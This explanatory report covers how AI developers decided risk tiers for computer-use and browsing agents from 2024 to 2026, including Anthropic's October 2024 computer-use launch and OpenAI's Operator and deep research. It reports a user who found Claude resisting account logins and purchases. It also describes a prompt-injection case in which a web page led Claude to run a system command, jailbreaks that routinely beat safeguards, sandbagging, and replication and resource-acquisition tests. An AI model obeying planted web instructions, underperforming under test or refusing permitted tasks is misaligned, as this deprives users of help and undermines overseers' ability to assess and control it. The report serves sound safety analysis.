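# Risk-tier decisions for computer-use and browsing agents, 2024 to 2026

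## How developers decide which risk tier an agent belongs in

Computer-use and browsing agents are AI systems that operate software on a person's behalf. A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, responds with a mouse movement or keystroke, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it finishes the task or gives up. A browsing agent does much the same inside a web browser. Many products also give the model a terminal, a text window where it can write and run code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its first computer-use model in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google released theirs in 2025.

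All three companies also publish frameworks for managing severe risk. Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and commits the developer to extra safeguards once a model reaches one. Before launching a model, the developer tests it and announces a determination of whether it has reached a threshold. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven more companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the frameworks when they wrote their own rules.

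The frameworks mostly assign tiers to models, but an agent is a product that combines a model with tools and permission to use them. The developer therefore has to decide whether the tools change the risk tier. If it thinks they don't, the agent inherits the model's tier. If it thinks they might, it has to test again.

### What the tools add

A chat model produces text, and a person has to act on it. With a browser, the model can fill in an order form itself. With a terminal, it can run the code it has written, read the error message and try again, repeating this for many steps without further instructions.

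The frameworks cover very large risks, and computer use bears on some more directly than others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The connection to cyberattacks is direct because they take place on computers, so a model that can operate a computer can in principle carry out an attack as well as advise on it. The connection to biological weapons is looser. OpenAI does test whether a model can work with relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials online, but an attacker who can follow instructions can also place an order without help, and the laboratory work can't be done through a browser.

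The better argument for worrying about biology concerns persistence. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's discussions with biosecurity specialists highlighted that a model could contribute mostly by helping with slow processes that require repeated interactions. An agent that can sustain a long task seems better suited to such processes than a model that answers one question at a time. Anthropic also listed stronger tool use among the improvements that distinguished Claude Opus 4 from a weaker model in the same family.

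Giving a model tools can also remove a safeguard. A developer may need to show that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims nobody gave it, could not cause a catastrophe on its own. One argument OpenAI accepts is that the model lacks the means to act because it has no open internet access, few credentials, and a sealed-off file system. A browsing agent has some of those means by design, so its developer has to rely more on the remaining arguments, such as monitoring or evidence that the model reliably follows instructions.

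### Three sets of thresholds

Since April 2025, OpenAI has used two thresholds, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical covers those that could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background"), measured against unlimited use of the tools of 2021, and so enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. | Either the model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the top danger class of the US Centers for Disease Control; or, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel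 biological threat "without human intervention". |
| Cybersecurity | The model clears away bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" without a person doing the work. | Either the model, equipped with tools, finds and develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved; or it devises and executes novel attack strategies from end to end against hardened targets, given "only a high level desired goal". |

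A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened target is one whose owner has worked to protect it. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, and rates a model High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The company may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The safeguard requirement for a Critical model begins during development, and in the April 2025 text OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified what safeguards would suffice.

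The word "counterfactual" in the biological definition refers to uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they had without it. OpenAI uses 2021 as the baseline, when search engines and online shops already existed. A browser therefore adds little uplift by itself, and the relevant question is how much more a novice can do when the model operates it. Because OpenAI measures the total gain since 2021, not the gain over the previous version of the product, a feature that adds only a little can push a model over the threshold if the model was already close to it.

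Both Critical definitions mention tools. OpenAI's plain-language restatement of the cyber definition in *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the model could do "with the right tools and access". The High definitions don't mention tools, although it is hard to picture a model automating a whole cyber operation without a terminal. Autonomy has had no tier of its own since April 2025, when OpenAI demoted "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions such as a cyberattack without human direction, to a list of topics for further research. For that topic, OpenAI proposes a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in any category. But in the definitions, only the cyber category triggers such safeguards, as an outside critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

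Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) ties its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered standards of protection. ASL-2, the baseline, includes training the model to avoid harm, automated detection of misuse, a published model card, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from most non-state attackers. The threshold that matters most for agents in this period is CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. This user closely resembles OpenAI's novice.

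Anthropic's 2025 policy differed from OpenAI's in two ways. Anthropic set no cyber threshold and promised only to keep assessing cyber operations. It also required precautionary designation, meaning that if the company could not show a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI's 2025 text has no such rule for an uncertain tier, but the company has behaved similarly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements, reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI did so again in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a model still under development.

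Anthropic has since moved away from the numbered levels. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the ASL-3 protections for models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. But the policy's recommendations for the industry now call for "a strong argument" from the developer that the risk is low, whereas the old policy named a level.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as levels at which AI models or systems may, without mitigation, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level, Google reviews a safety case, which is a detailed analysis of how it has made the risk manageable. In April 2026 the company added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less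 extreme risks sooner.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure. It begins with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that it can rerun for every launch. These tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities. For example, it would be unethical to ask a novice to build a biological weapon, so the biological tests pose problems from five stages of the process, from the first idea to release, including laboratory troubleshooting. Each scalable evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the actual threshold for a risk tier.

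Staff compile the scores, and anything that should affect how they are interpreted, into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed one and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a deep dive, which might involve having human experts attack the model, consulting specialists, or having an outside party run a wet-lab trial.

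OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how good the tests are, rather than by applying a formula to the scores. In the 2026 governance document, OpenAI added that some tests can help to rule a threshold out, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has reached it. A test of textbook virology might work this way, since a model that fails it is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through laboratory work, but one that passes may still be no help in a laboratory.

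This leaves much to the judgment of the people applying the framework. The framework does not set the indicative scores, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes it for including almost nothing on the evaluations, so outsiders have to look for them in the system cards that OpenAI publishes at launch. The Safety Advisory Group is also not independent. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and chair. Leadership also makes every final decision, and can reject the group's advice or act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

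When the group rates a model High, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they performed in testing, and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or calls for stronger safeguards or a narrower launch.

Anthropic's process was shorter. Under the 2025 policy, staff wrote a Capability Report arguing that the threshold was far enough away, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the decision. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company oversight body, before deployment.

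### Testing a model that does not refuse

Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on weapons questions may show only that the model declined to answer. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI requires this version to have a negligible rate of safety refusals on the relevant tests and to be run at the most capable settings with the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's reason, given in its 2025 policy, is that it should assume somebody will find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, or will steal the weights and retrain them.

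Elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, is never complete. A model that fails a task in testing may still be capable of it, because the testers had only a particular scaffold and limited time. Attackers have longer, and scaffolds improve after testing ends. OpenAI therefore treats any one-off result as a lower bound on ability. It also allows for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse under test than it would in real use. In 2025, Anthropic left a margin by asking whether a model was likely to reach a threshold after foreseeable improvements in prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task).

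Whether an agent can reasonably inherit the original model's risk tier depends largely on how that model was tested. If testers gave it a good browser and a terminal, they evaluated something close to the agent, and inheriting the tier is reasonable. If they tested it only by question and answer, the result is a lower bound on capability that the agent may well exceed, and an inherited tier would rest on a test of a different system.

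### When a new feature reopens the question

Under OpenAI's general rule, a new or updated deployment comes under review if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The company gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agentic system, including an important one used only inside the company, that represents a "substantial increase in the capability frontier";
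- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features", if the change means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
- any incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) whose ability has risen unexpectedly and significantly.

However, under a footnote, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one it has already found to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its ability has risen significantly. If it is unclear whether a launch is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

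In 2025, Anthropic required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Effective compute converts better performance into the extra training computation it would have taken. Anthropic counted agent scaffolding among the fine-tuning and elicitation methods. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

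The calendar rule is crude, but it addresses a weakness in OpenAI's scheme. OpenAI's thresholds are based on total uplift since 2021, while the triggers for reassessing an existing model depend on individual changes. A developer could add a browser, a terminal and longer memory in successive months, judge each addition too small to require reassessment, and end up with a product that nobody has tested as a whole. Scheduled reviews would eventually catch this. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its most capable models under European law. In its governance document, it undertakes to consider every six months whether the published risk report needs updating, and lists new integrations that materially increase risk as grounds for doing so sooner.

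### An invented case

Suppose a developer that follows OpenAI's rules releases a chat model called Merlin in January and determines that it is below High in both biology and cybersecurity. In May, the developer fine-tunes Merlin to use tools and sells it with a browser and a terminal.

Several clauses could require a new determination. The developer never had to write a Safeguards Report for Merlin because it was below High, so the general rule applies as soon as High becomes plausible. A browser and a terminal are significant new features on most readings. They may make the January report inapplicable, depending on how Merlin was tested. If it only answered questions, nobody has measured what it can do with a command line, and the cyber half of the report looks out of date. The clause on agentic systems might also apply if Merlin with tools can do things that no earlier system could.

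The developer could also reasonably argue for keeping the current tier. It might point out that the January tests already used a terminal. It might argue that Merlin does not advance the frontier because a stronger model from the same developer has been running the same tools since March, although OpenAI does not specify whose frontier counts. It could also cite the footnote, since the May version is fine-tuned from a model below High. This last argument is the weakest, because training a model to use tools is a reason to suspect that its ability has risen.

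Suppose the developer does rerun the tests, and the indicative threshold on a set of hacking exercises is 60 percent. Merlin solved 25 percent in January and solves 50 percent now. The Safety Advisory Group may leave the tier unchanged because the score is below the threshold. Or it may reason that 50 percent is a lower bound, that the score has doubled in four months, and that professional hackers should test the agent for a few weeks before anyone decides. Both courses comply with the framework. The biology scores may barely change, because Merlin has gained no virology knowledge since January.

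The answer would be different if Merlin had been rated High in biology from the start. The tier would be settled and a Safeguards Report would exist, but the report might describe filters that screen conversations between a person and a model. The developer would have to check whether those filters also screen the web pages the agent opens and the commands it runs. If they do not, the report no longer covers the product.

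Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the launch date could determine whether the agent needed a full assessment. A May launch falls four months after the last one, so it would need no further testing unless effective compute had increased greatly or the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. The same product launched in August would need the full assessment. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. An agent built on a previously released model would seldom require one, although the company's periodic Risk Reports would still cover it. Google's definition of a Critical Capability Level includes "systems", which leaves room to assess Merlin and its tools together, but in October 2025 Google placed a computer-use model outside its framework.

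## October 2024: Anthropic keeps its first computer-use model at ASL-2

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, with computer use as a public beta. Developers reached the feature through Anthropic's API and supplied the computer for the model to operate. Replit, DoorDash and other companies had already begun trying it on jobs of dozens or even hundreds of steps, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had determined that the ASL-2 Standard "remains appropriate for this model".

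Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier. The new version had two thresholds that could have required stronger safeguards. One covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other covered autonomous AI research, and a model would reach it by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically speeding up AI development. Cyber operations had no threshold, as in the 2025 policy. All of Anthropic's models then operated at ASL-2 (*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024), so the company had to decide whether the upgraded model, which could now use a mouse and keyboard, belonged at ASL-3.

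### How well the model used a computer

Claude worked from screenshots and counted how many pixels to move the cursor before clicking. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company trained this skill on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The model applied it to other software faster than the researchers had expected. It still had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and because it saw the screen only as a series of screenshots, it could miss a brief notification. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude stopped a long screen recording by mistake and lost the footage.

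Anthropic measured the skill with OSWorld, a public set of everyday computer tasks. They run on Linux with free programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome, and about a third involve more than one application, according to the research group Epoch AI. They are also short. The median time for a person is about 112 seconds, Epoch AI reports in *Where is my ten minute AGI?* The launch's system card, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, gives these success rates for the model working from screenshots alone:

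| OSWorld tasks | Claude, up to 15 steps | Claude, up to 50 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22% | 72.36% |
| Office software | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.79% |
| Professional software | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.47% |
| Workflows across several applications | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.27% |

The next-best system scored 7.8 percent. Anthropic raised the number of steps and improved the prompt at the same time, and together these changes lifted the overall score by nearly half. This suggests that a first measurement of a new skill can considerably understate it. Later systems did better, with the best scoring a little over 40 percent by the time Epoch AI wrote about the benchmark.

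### The premise about existing skills

Anthropic's central premise was that computer use mainly involves "lowering the barrier" for a model to apply its existing abilities, and adds little to them. For example, a model that could already explain a tax form can now fill one in on screen, using the same knowledge of tax. The company therefore expected the new problems to be mostly present-day ones, such as spam and fraud. It then checked whether computer use also increased the catastrophic risks covered by its policy.

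The premise is plausible, but it is not enough to determine a risk tier. The CBRN threshold measures how much a model helps someone do harm, and that help can grow while the model's skills stay the same. If a model already had dangerous knowledge that people struggled to put into practice, making it easier to apply would be the kind of uplift the threshold describes. So Anthropic also needed to show that the model's existing skills were too weak to cause a catastrophe, however easily someone could apply them.

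It made that case in three short arguments, one for each area of risk, and called them preliminary reasoning. Anthropic concluded from them that its current threat models or evaluations adequately captured the risks of computer use at this level of capability. The company ran its usual tests for dangerous abilities on the upgraded model, but described none in which the model attempted a weapons, hacking or autonomy task by operating a computer through its screen.

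### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic argued that computer use was unlikely to add much extreme risk from CBRN weapons unless the model also performed well enough on tests of knowledge and skills. This argument assumes that would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge, that Anthropic's tests measure the knowledge they lack, and that the model had not yet scored high enough to cause concern.

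The best public evidence comes from the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that tested the model before its release. The US institute used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model did significantly worse than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols and at planning molecular cloning, the copying of DNA sequences inside living cells. This supports Anthropic's view that the model lacked important knowledge.

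US AISI ran two of the question sets both with and without Python software for analysing biological sequences. The software made no clear difference on the cloning questions. On 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, it raised the model's score from well below that of the human experts to slightly above it. Tools alone therefore changed a score on a risk-relevant test, but this does not refute Anthropic's argument about computer use, because the model was using Python rather than a graphical interface. US AISI expected that graphical interfaces and web search would probably raise the scores further.

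The argument would fail if a model did well on the knowledge tests. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the CBRN threshold. The argument would also fail if an agent could look up whatever it did not know, since a test without a browser would then understate what the agent could do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined this kind of retrieval in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Finally, the argument would fail if evidence showed that attackers give up because the work is long and tedious, rather than because they lack knowledge. The biosecurity specialists Anthropic later consulted gave some support to this explanation.

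### Cybersecurity

Anthropic argued that computer use probably gives cyberattackers little that existing tools do not. Hackers work largely by typing commands and running scripts, and a developer could already connect Claude to a terminal. Anthropic accepted that the feature might help novices run attack scripts through a graphical interface, but it believed people who needed that much automation probably lacked the other knowledge required to pose an extreme threat.

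The last step is the weak point, because the model operating the computer can also supply hacking knowledge. Whether the novice is dangerous depends on how much it can supply. UK AISI tested this with 47 challenges that required the model to break into a system or program and find a hidden string of text. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The model solved 90 percent of the challenges rated suitable for a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with little security training. It solved 36 percent of those at the "apprentice" level, meaning one to three years of professional experience. The previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29 percent of the apprentice challenges, a difference of one challenge out of 14.

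US AISI found no sign of a large improvement either. The model solved 32.5 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best older model tested, again a difference of one challenge. It would have given a novice an assistant less skilled than a junior professional. Under its policy, Anthropic was watching for a far greater capability, the ability to carry out sophisticated, destructive attacks that might chain together several unknown software flaws or involve large, well-hidden intrusions. Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable in October 2024, but it would not hold for a model with a professional's knowledge of hacking.

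The argument would also fail if a browser helped much more than a terminal in some attacks. Social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access, is a good candidate because it often involves email, social media and false accounts. UK AISI listed it among the skills relevant to cyber risk but did not test it in this exercise. When Anthropic's staff looked for ways to abuse computer use, they identified creating accounts and distributing content on a large scale, but judged none of the risks they found to be imminent.

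### Autonomy

The third argument concerned models that might act dangerously without human direction. Anthropic looked for early signs of this by testing software engineering, since a model that could carry out AI research by itself would presumably have to be a good engineer first. Under its policy, the company could rule out the AI research threshold by showing that a model could not complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks. Because programmers work mostly in text, which a model can read and write without a mouse, Anthropic judged that visual computer use did not seem to be a necessary step toward this kind of engineering, and that its software tests were sufficient.

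The model's uneven abilities fit this account. It fixed 49 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, but completed only 14.9 percent of the OSWorld tasks under the standard limit. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work autonomously, later found the same split across many models. It compared their "time horizons", meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software and reasoning, with a warning that the results for any single benchmark are noisy. At that ratio, a model that could handle 100-minute software tasks could handle only one to two and a half minutes of work on a screen. Anthropic's software tests would probably have raised concern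 long before a model became good at using a computer.

But this covers only autonomy that depends on software engineering. In the same policy, Anthropic named autonomous replication as another capability that might deserve attention at the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. A model that copied itself to other machines and kept itself running would need accounts, money and rented servers, and most of the services that provide them have websites designed for people. If a model with mediocre programming skills could obtain those things through a browser, Anthropic's software tests would measure the wrong skill.

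Ordinary use of the product could not show whether Claude could do this, because Anthropic had discouraged it from trying. In *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a user called Nearcyan, who spent eight hours with the new model and eventually got it to order lunch. Nearcyan reported that it resisted logging into accounts and making purchases, and that the previous version had worked better for this because it objected less. A proper test would have needed a helpful-only version of the model with a browser, an account and a budget.

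### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic described its tests for catastrophic risk in general terms. They included automated questions about CBRN knowledge, tests of whether the model improved non-experts' work, hacking challenges, and programming tasks in which the model's code had to pass checks. The company reported that the upgraded model was stronger in every domain but did not require ASL-3 safeguards in any of them.

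It gave no scores for the CBRN and hacking tests, or for the programming tests it used to judge autonomy, and did not say what scores would have caused concern. Readers could see that the model had moved closer to the thresholds, but not how far away it still was. The cyber finding is particularly hard to interpret because the policy set no cyber threshold.

In its October 15 policy update, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model to be low. For the October launch, Anthropic said it had used stronger elicitation than before, but gave no further detail.

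Anthropic wrote in the addendum that the model "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in its policy. That policy, like the 2025 version, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic published no effective-compute figure. The six-month condition probably did not apply, because Anthropic had assessed the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released four months earlier, in June.

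Anthropic's tests therefore went beyond what its policy required. The company also did not have to make the case required for a comprehensive assessment, which would have meant mapping the most likely routes to catastrophe, showing that researchers could not draw the dangerous skill out of a version without safety training, and forecasting how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. Neither condition made a new tool, by itself, a reason to reassess a model, so Anthropic could have launched computer use without writing any analysis of how it affected the risk tier. It deserves some credit for publishing one.

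### The outside tests

The two institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch and published them four weeks after it, on November 19. Their joint summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, also covers software development. US AISI had the model improve other machine-learning models. On a scale where 100 percent was the best improvement people had achieved, it averaged 57 percent, compared with 48 percent for the best older model. UK AISI found almost no change in software engineering, where the success rate went from 64 percent to 66, but a larger gain on general reasoning tasks, from 35 percent to 47.

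In many of these tests the model worked as an agent, taking one step after another until it finished or ran out of time. The tools that US AISI and UK AISI list are a command line, a Python interpreter, file editors, software for taking compiled programs apart, and a way to submit an answer. None of them involves a screen or a mouse. The institutes therefore didn't test the computer-use feature Anthropic had just released, and their results support Anthropic's three arguments only indirectly.

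The testers also warned readers against treating the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release, and noted that users would probably find techniques the testing had missed. UK AISI withheld all of its biology findings. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, records that outside testers reported results but made no statement about safety or fitness for release.

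US AISI got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and UK AISI reported that its own mix of public and private jailbreaks worked routinely. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy described the biology and safeguard results as significant shortcomings that raise alarming questions.

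These failures did not breach ASL-2, since only ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. But anyone with a published jailbreak could probably have obtained whatever dangerous help the model could give, so the determination had to rest on the limits of the model's capabilities.

METR separately assessed the model before the release and announced at launch that a report would follow soon. According to METR's *Evaluation reports*, the report was published on January 31, 2025, and also covered OpenAI's o1. When developers first got access to computer use, they could read that three outside organisations had examined the model, but they could not read any of the findings.

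### The case for releasing early

Anthropic wrote that once future models needed ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards because they posed catastrophic risks, "computer use might exacerbate those risks". It therefore argued for launching immediately, so that it could learn about the safety problems while its models still needed only ASL-2 safeguards, rather than adding computer use for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

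Some of those problems appeared at once. A user called Reworr set up a website containing an instruction to run a system command, and Claude visited the page and ran the command. Anthropic had warned of such attacks and advised developers to run the model on a separate virtual machine with limited access to sensitive data. It had also built automated classifiers to detect when computer use is happening and whether it is causing harm. With US elections two weeks away, Anthropic steered the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites.

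Mowshowitz considered the case for early release "a reasonable position to take". He thought any sufficiently advanced model could use a computer if given permission, and that a public demonstration might persuade people who would not believe an AI could do something until they saw it. He also quoted Jeffrey Ladish, who worried about the clear path from Claude 3.5 to agents smarter than humans that could reach everyone through the internet. Ladish was not worried about this model and did not object to companies building or releasing such products.

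Early release is a good way to find problems that a weak model already has, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page. It is much less useful for learning how browser access would affect a weapons project, because a weak model has little to contribute to one. Those risks would emerge only with more capable models, and by then developers would have built products that depend on computer use, making it harder to withdraw. The argument also doesn't show that the release had to be public, since Anthropic could have learned from a small group of vetted testers, though probably less and more slowly. Nearcyan suspected that competition and money also influenced the timing.

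Anthropic committed to studying how the threats changed as computer use improved, and to revising its evaluations accordingly. It did not specify an OSWorld score or any other result that would require it to reconsider the three arguments.

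## January to May 2025: Operator, deep research and the o3 version of Operator

OpenAI released Operator, its first computer-use agent, on January 23, 2025, three months after Anthropic's beta. Within two weeks, it also released deep research, a browsing agent that reads many web pages and writes a report on them. In May, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with a version of o3, a newer reasoning model. The company had rewritten its Preparedness Framework in April, so its ratings for the three products use two scales.

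| Category | Operator, January | Deep research, February | o3 Operator, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons (until April, also radiological and nuclear) | Low | Medium | Below High |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | Below High |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Category dropped |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Below High for AI self-improvement, the rest unrated |

### The release rule before April 2025

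OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The company scored each model before and after adding safety measures, and could release only models that scored Medium or below afterwards. It could continue developing a model that scored High, but not one that scored Critical.

OpenAI could therefore still release a model that started at High if safety measures lowered its score. It checked this by running the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this approach deeply confused, since safeguards usually work when somebody asks directly and fail when somebody uses a jailbreak. OpenAI also called the method flawed when abandoning it in April.

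### Operator: two ratings inherited, two retested

OpenAI built Operator on GPT-4o and trained it to read screenshots and use a cursor and keyboard. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator inherited GPT-4o's ratings of Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity. The Medium rating meant that the model could write about as persuasively as a typical person, such as an op-ed writer. The definition covered only the content, so giving the model a browser could not change the rating, even though an agent that can open accounts and post messages could help to spread propaganda. OpenAI addressed this risk through its usage policy. Keegan reported in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer* that the policy forbade impersonation, fake reviews and fake profiles.

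For the other two categories, OpenAI looked for existing tests of its own whose results computer use could plausibly affect. It found two, adapted them to be done through a screen, and ran them on a version of Operator without safety measures. Anthropic had not described any such test in October.

One test measured whether Operator could use online tools and suppliers to complete a key step in making a biological agent. Operator succeeded on 1 percent of the tasks. OpenAI published three tasks it called representative, but Operator passed one of them in all ten attempts and another in two out of ten. If every task counted equally, a 1 percent average would require at least eighty tasks, with Operator failing nearly all the others. OpenAI did not say how many tasks there were.

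The other test measured whether the agent could acquire money, computing power and a working copy of a language model. Operator scored zero on two of the three full tasks. The third involved signing up with a cloud provider and reaching the last payment step for a rented machine. Operator succeeded at this 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent with more detailed prompts. OpenAI still rated it Low, because a higher rating required a score above 10 percent on all the main tasks.

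That rating fits the written definitions badly, because Operator fell between Low and Medium. A model at Low took discrete actions when told to, which limited it to single-step tasks, but Keegan found a demonstration in which Operator took 152 steps to complete a grammar quiz. A model at Medium could "robustly complete a diverse set of chained actions and acquire resources", and OpenAI's example was starting up a rented server. Operator could do something close to that example, but not robustly or across a diverse set of tasks.

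In both tests, Operator failed largely because it misread the screen. It navigated to the right page of a genetic database in all ten attempts but miscopied the sequence each time. It made the same kind of mistake with passwords for software services and with Bitcoin addresses. GPT-4o, which took the original version of the replication test, created a Bitcoin wallet in 86 percent of attempts, compared with 10 percent for Operator. Low was a fair rating in January because working through a screen had made the model less capable. But the rating depended on Operator's trouble reading the screen, which a later model might not have.

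In March, OpenAI offered the same model to selected developers, who could use it to operate a whole desktop. OpenAI warned of spam and fraud on a larger scale, and of developers rewriting the model's instructions to get around its refusals. It had testers look for such problems but reported no new tests in the four rated categories. This leaves only a small gap in the testing for autonomy, because the January replication test had already used a desktop.

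### Deep research: Medium in every category

Deep research ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for browsing. It could search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code in an environment without internet access. AIwire's *OpenAI's New Research-Focused AI Agent and Altman's Open Source Revelation* (2025) had reported the launch by February 4, but OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated February 25. Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025) noted that OpenAI extended the tool to its $20-a-month subscribers that day. OpenAI wrote that it had completed its framework tests before the first launch, but subscribers to the $200 plan used the product for three weeks before anyone outside the company could read the results.

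The Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium in all four categories, the highest rating that still allowed a release. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. Its autonomy rating rested mainly on programming, as it fixed 68 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Programming had also made o3-mini the first model to reach Medium for autonomy, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*. In practice, the autonomy category measured skill with code more than freedom to act. Operator was rated Low for autonomy although it could shop, send email and rent a server, while deep research was rated Medium although it could do none of these things and OpenAI had even stopped it from composing its own web addresses.

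Readers preferred the model's arguments to those of a typical person on a debating forum about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Alongside the persuasion rating, OpenAI argued that a propagandist would choose a cheaper, faster and less wordy product. It added that it was rethinking the persuasion category, because real influence also depends on how people target and distribute their material.

In biology, OpenAI concluded that deep research could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, which met its definition of Medium risk. It also warned that, on several tests, its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do the same, which would be High risk. OpenAI expected its models to reach that level soon.

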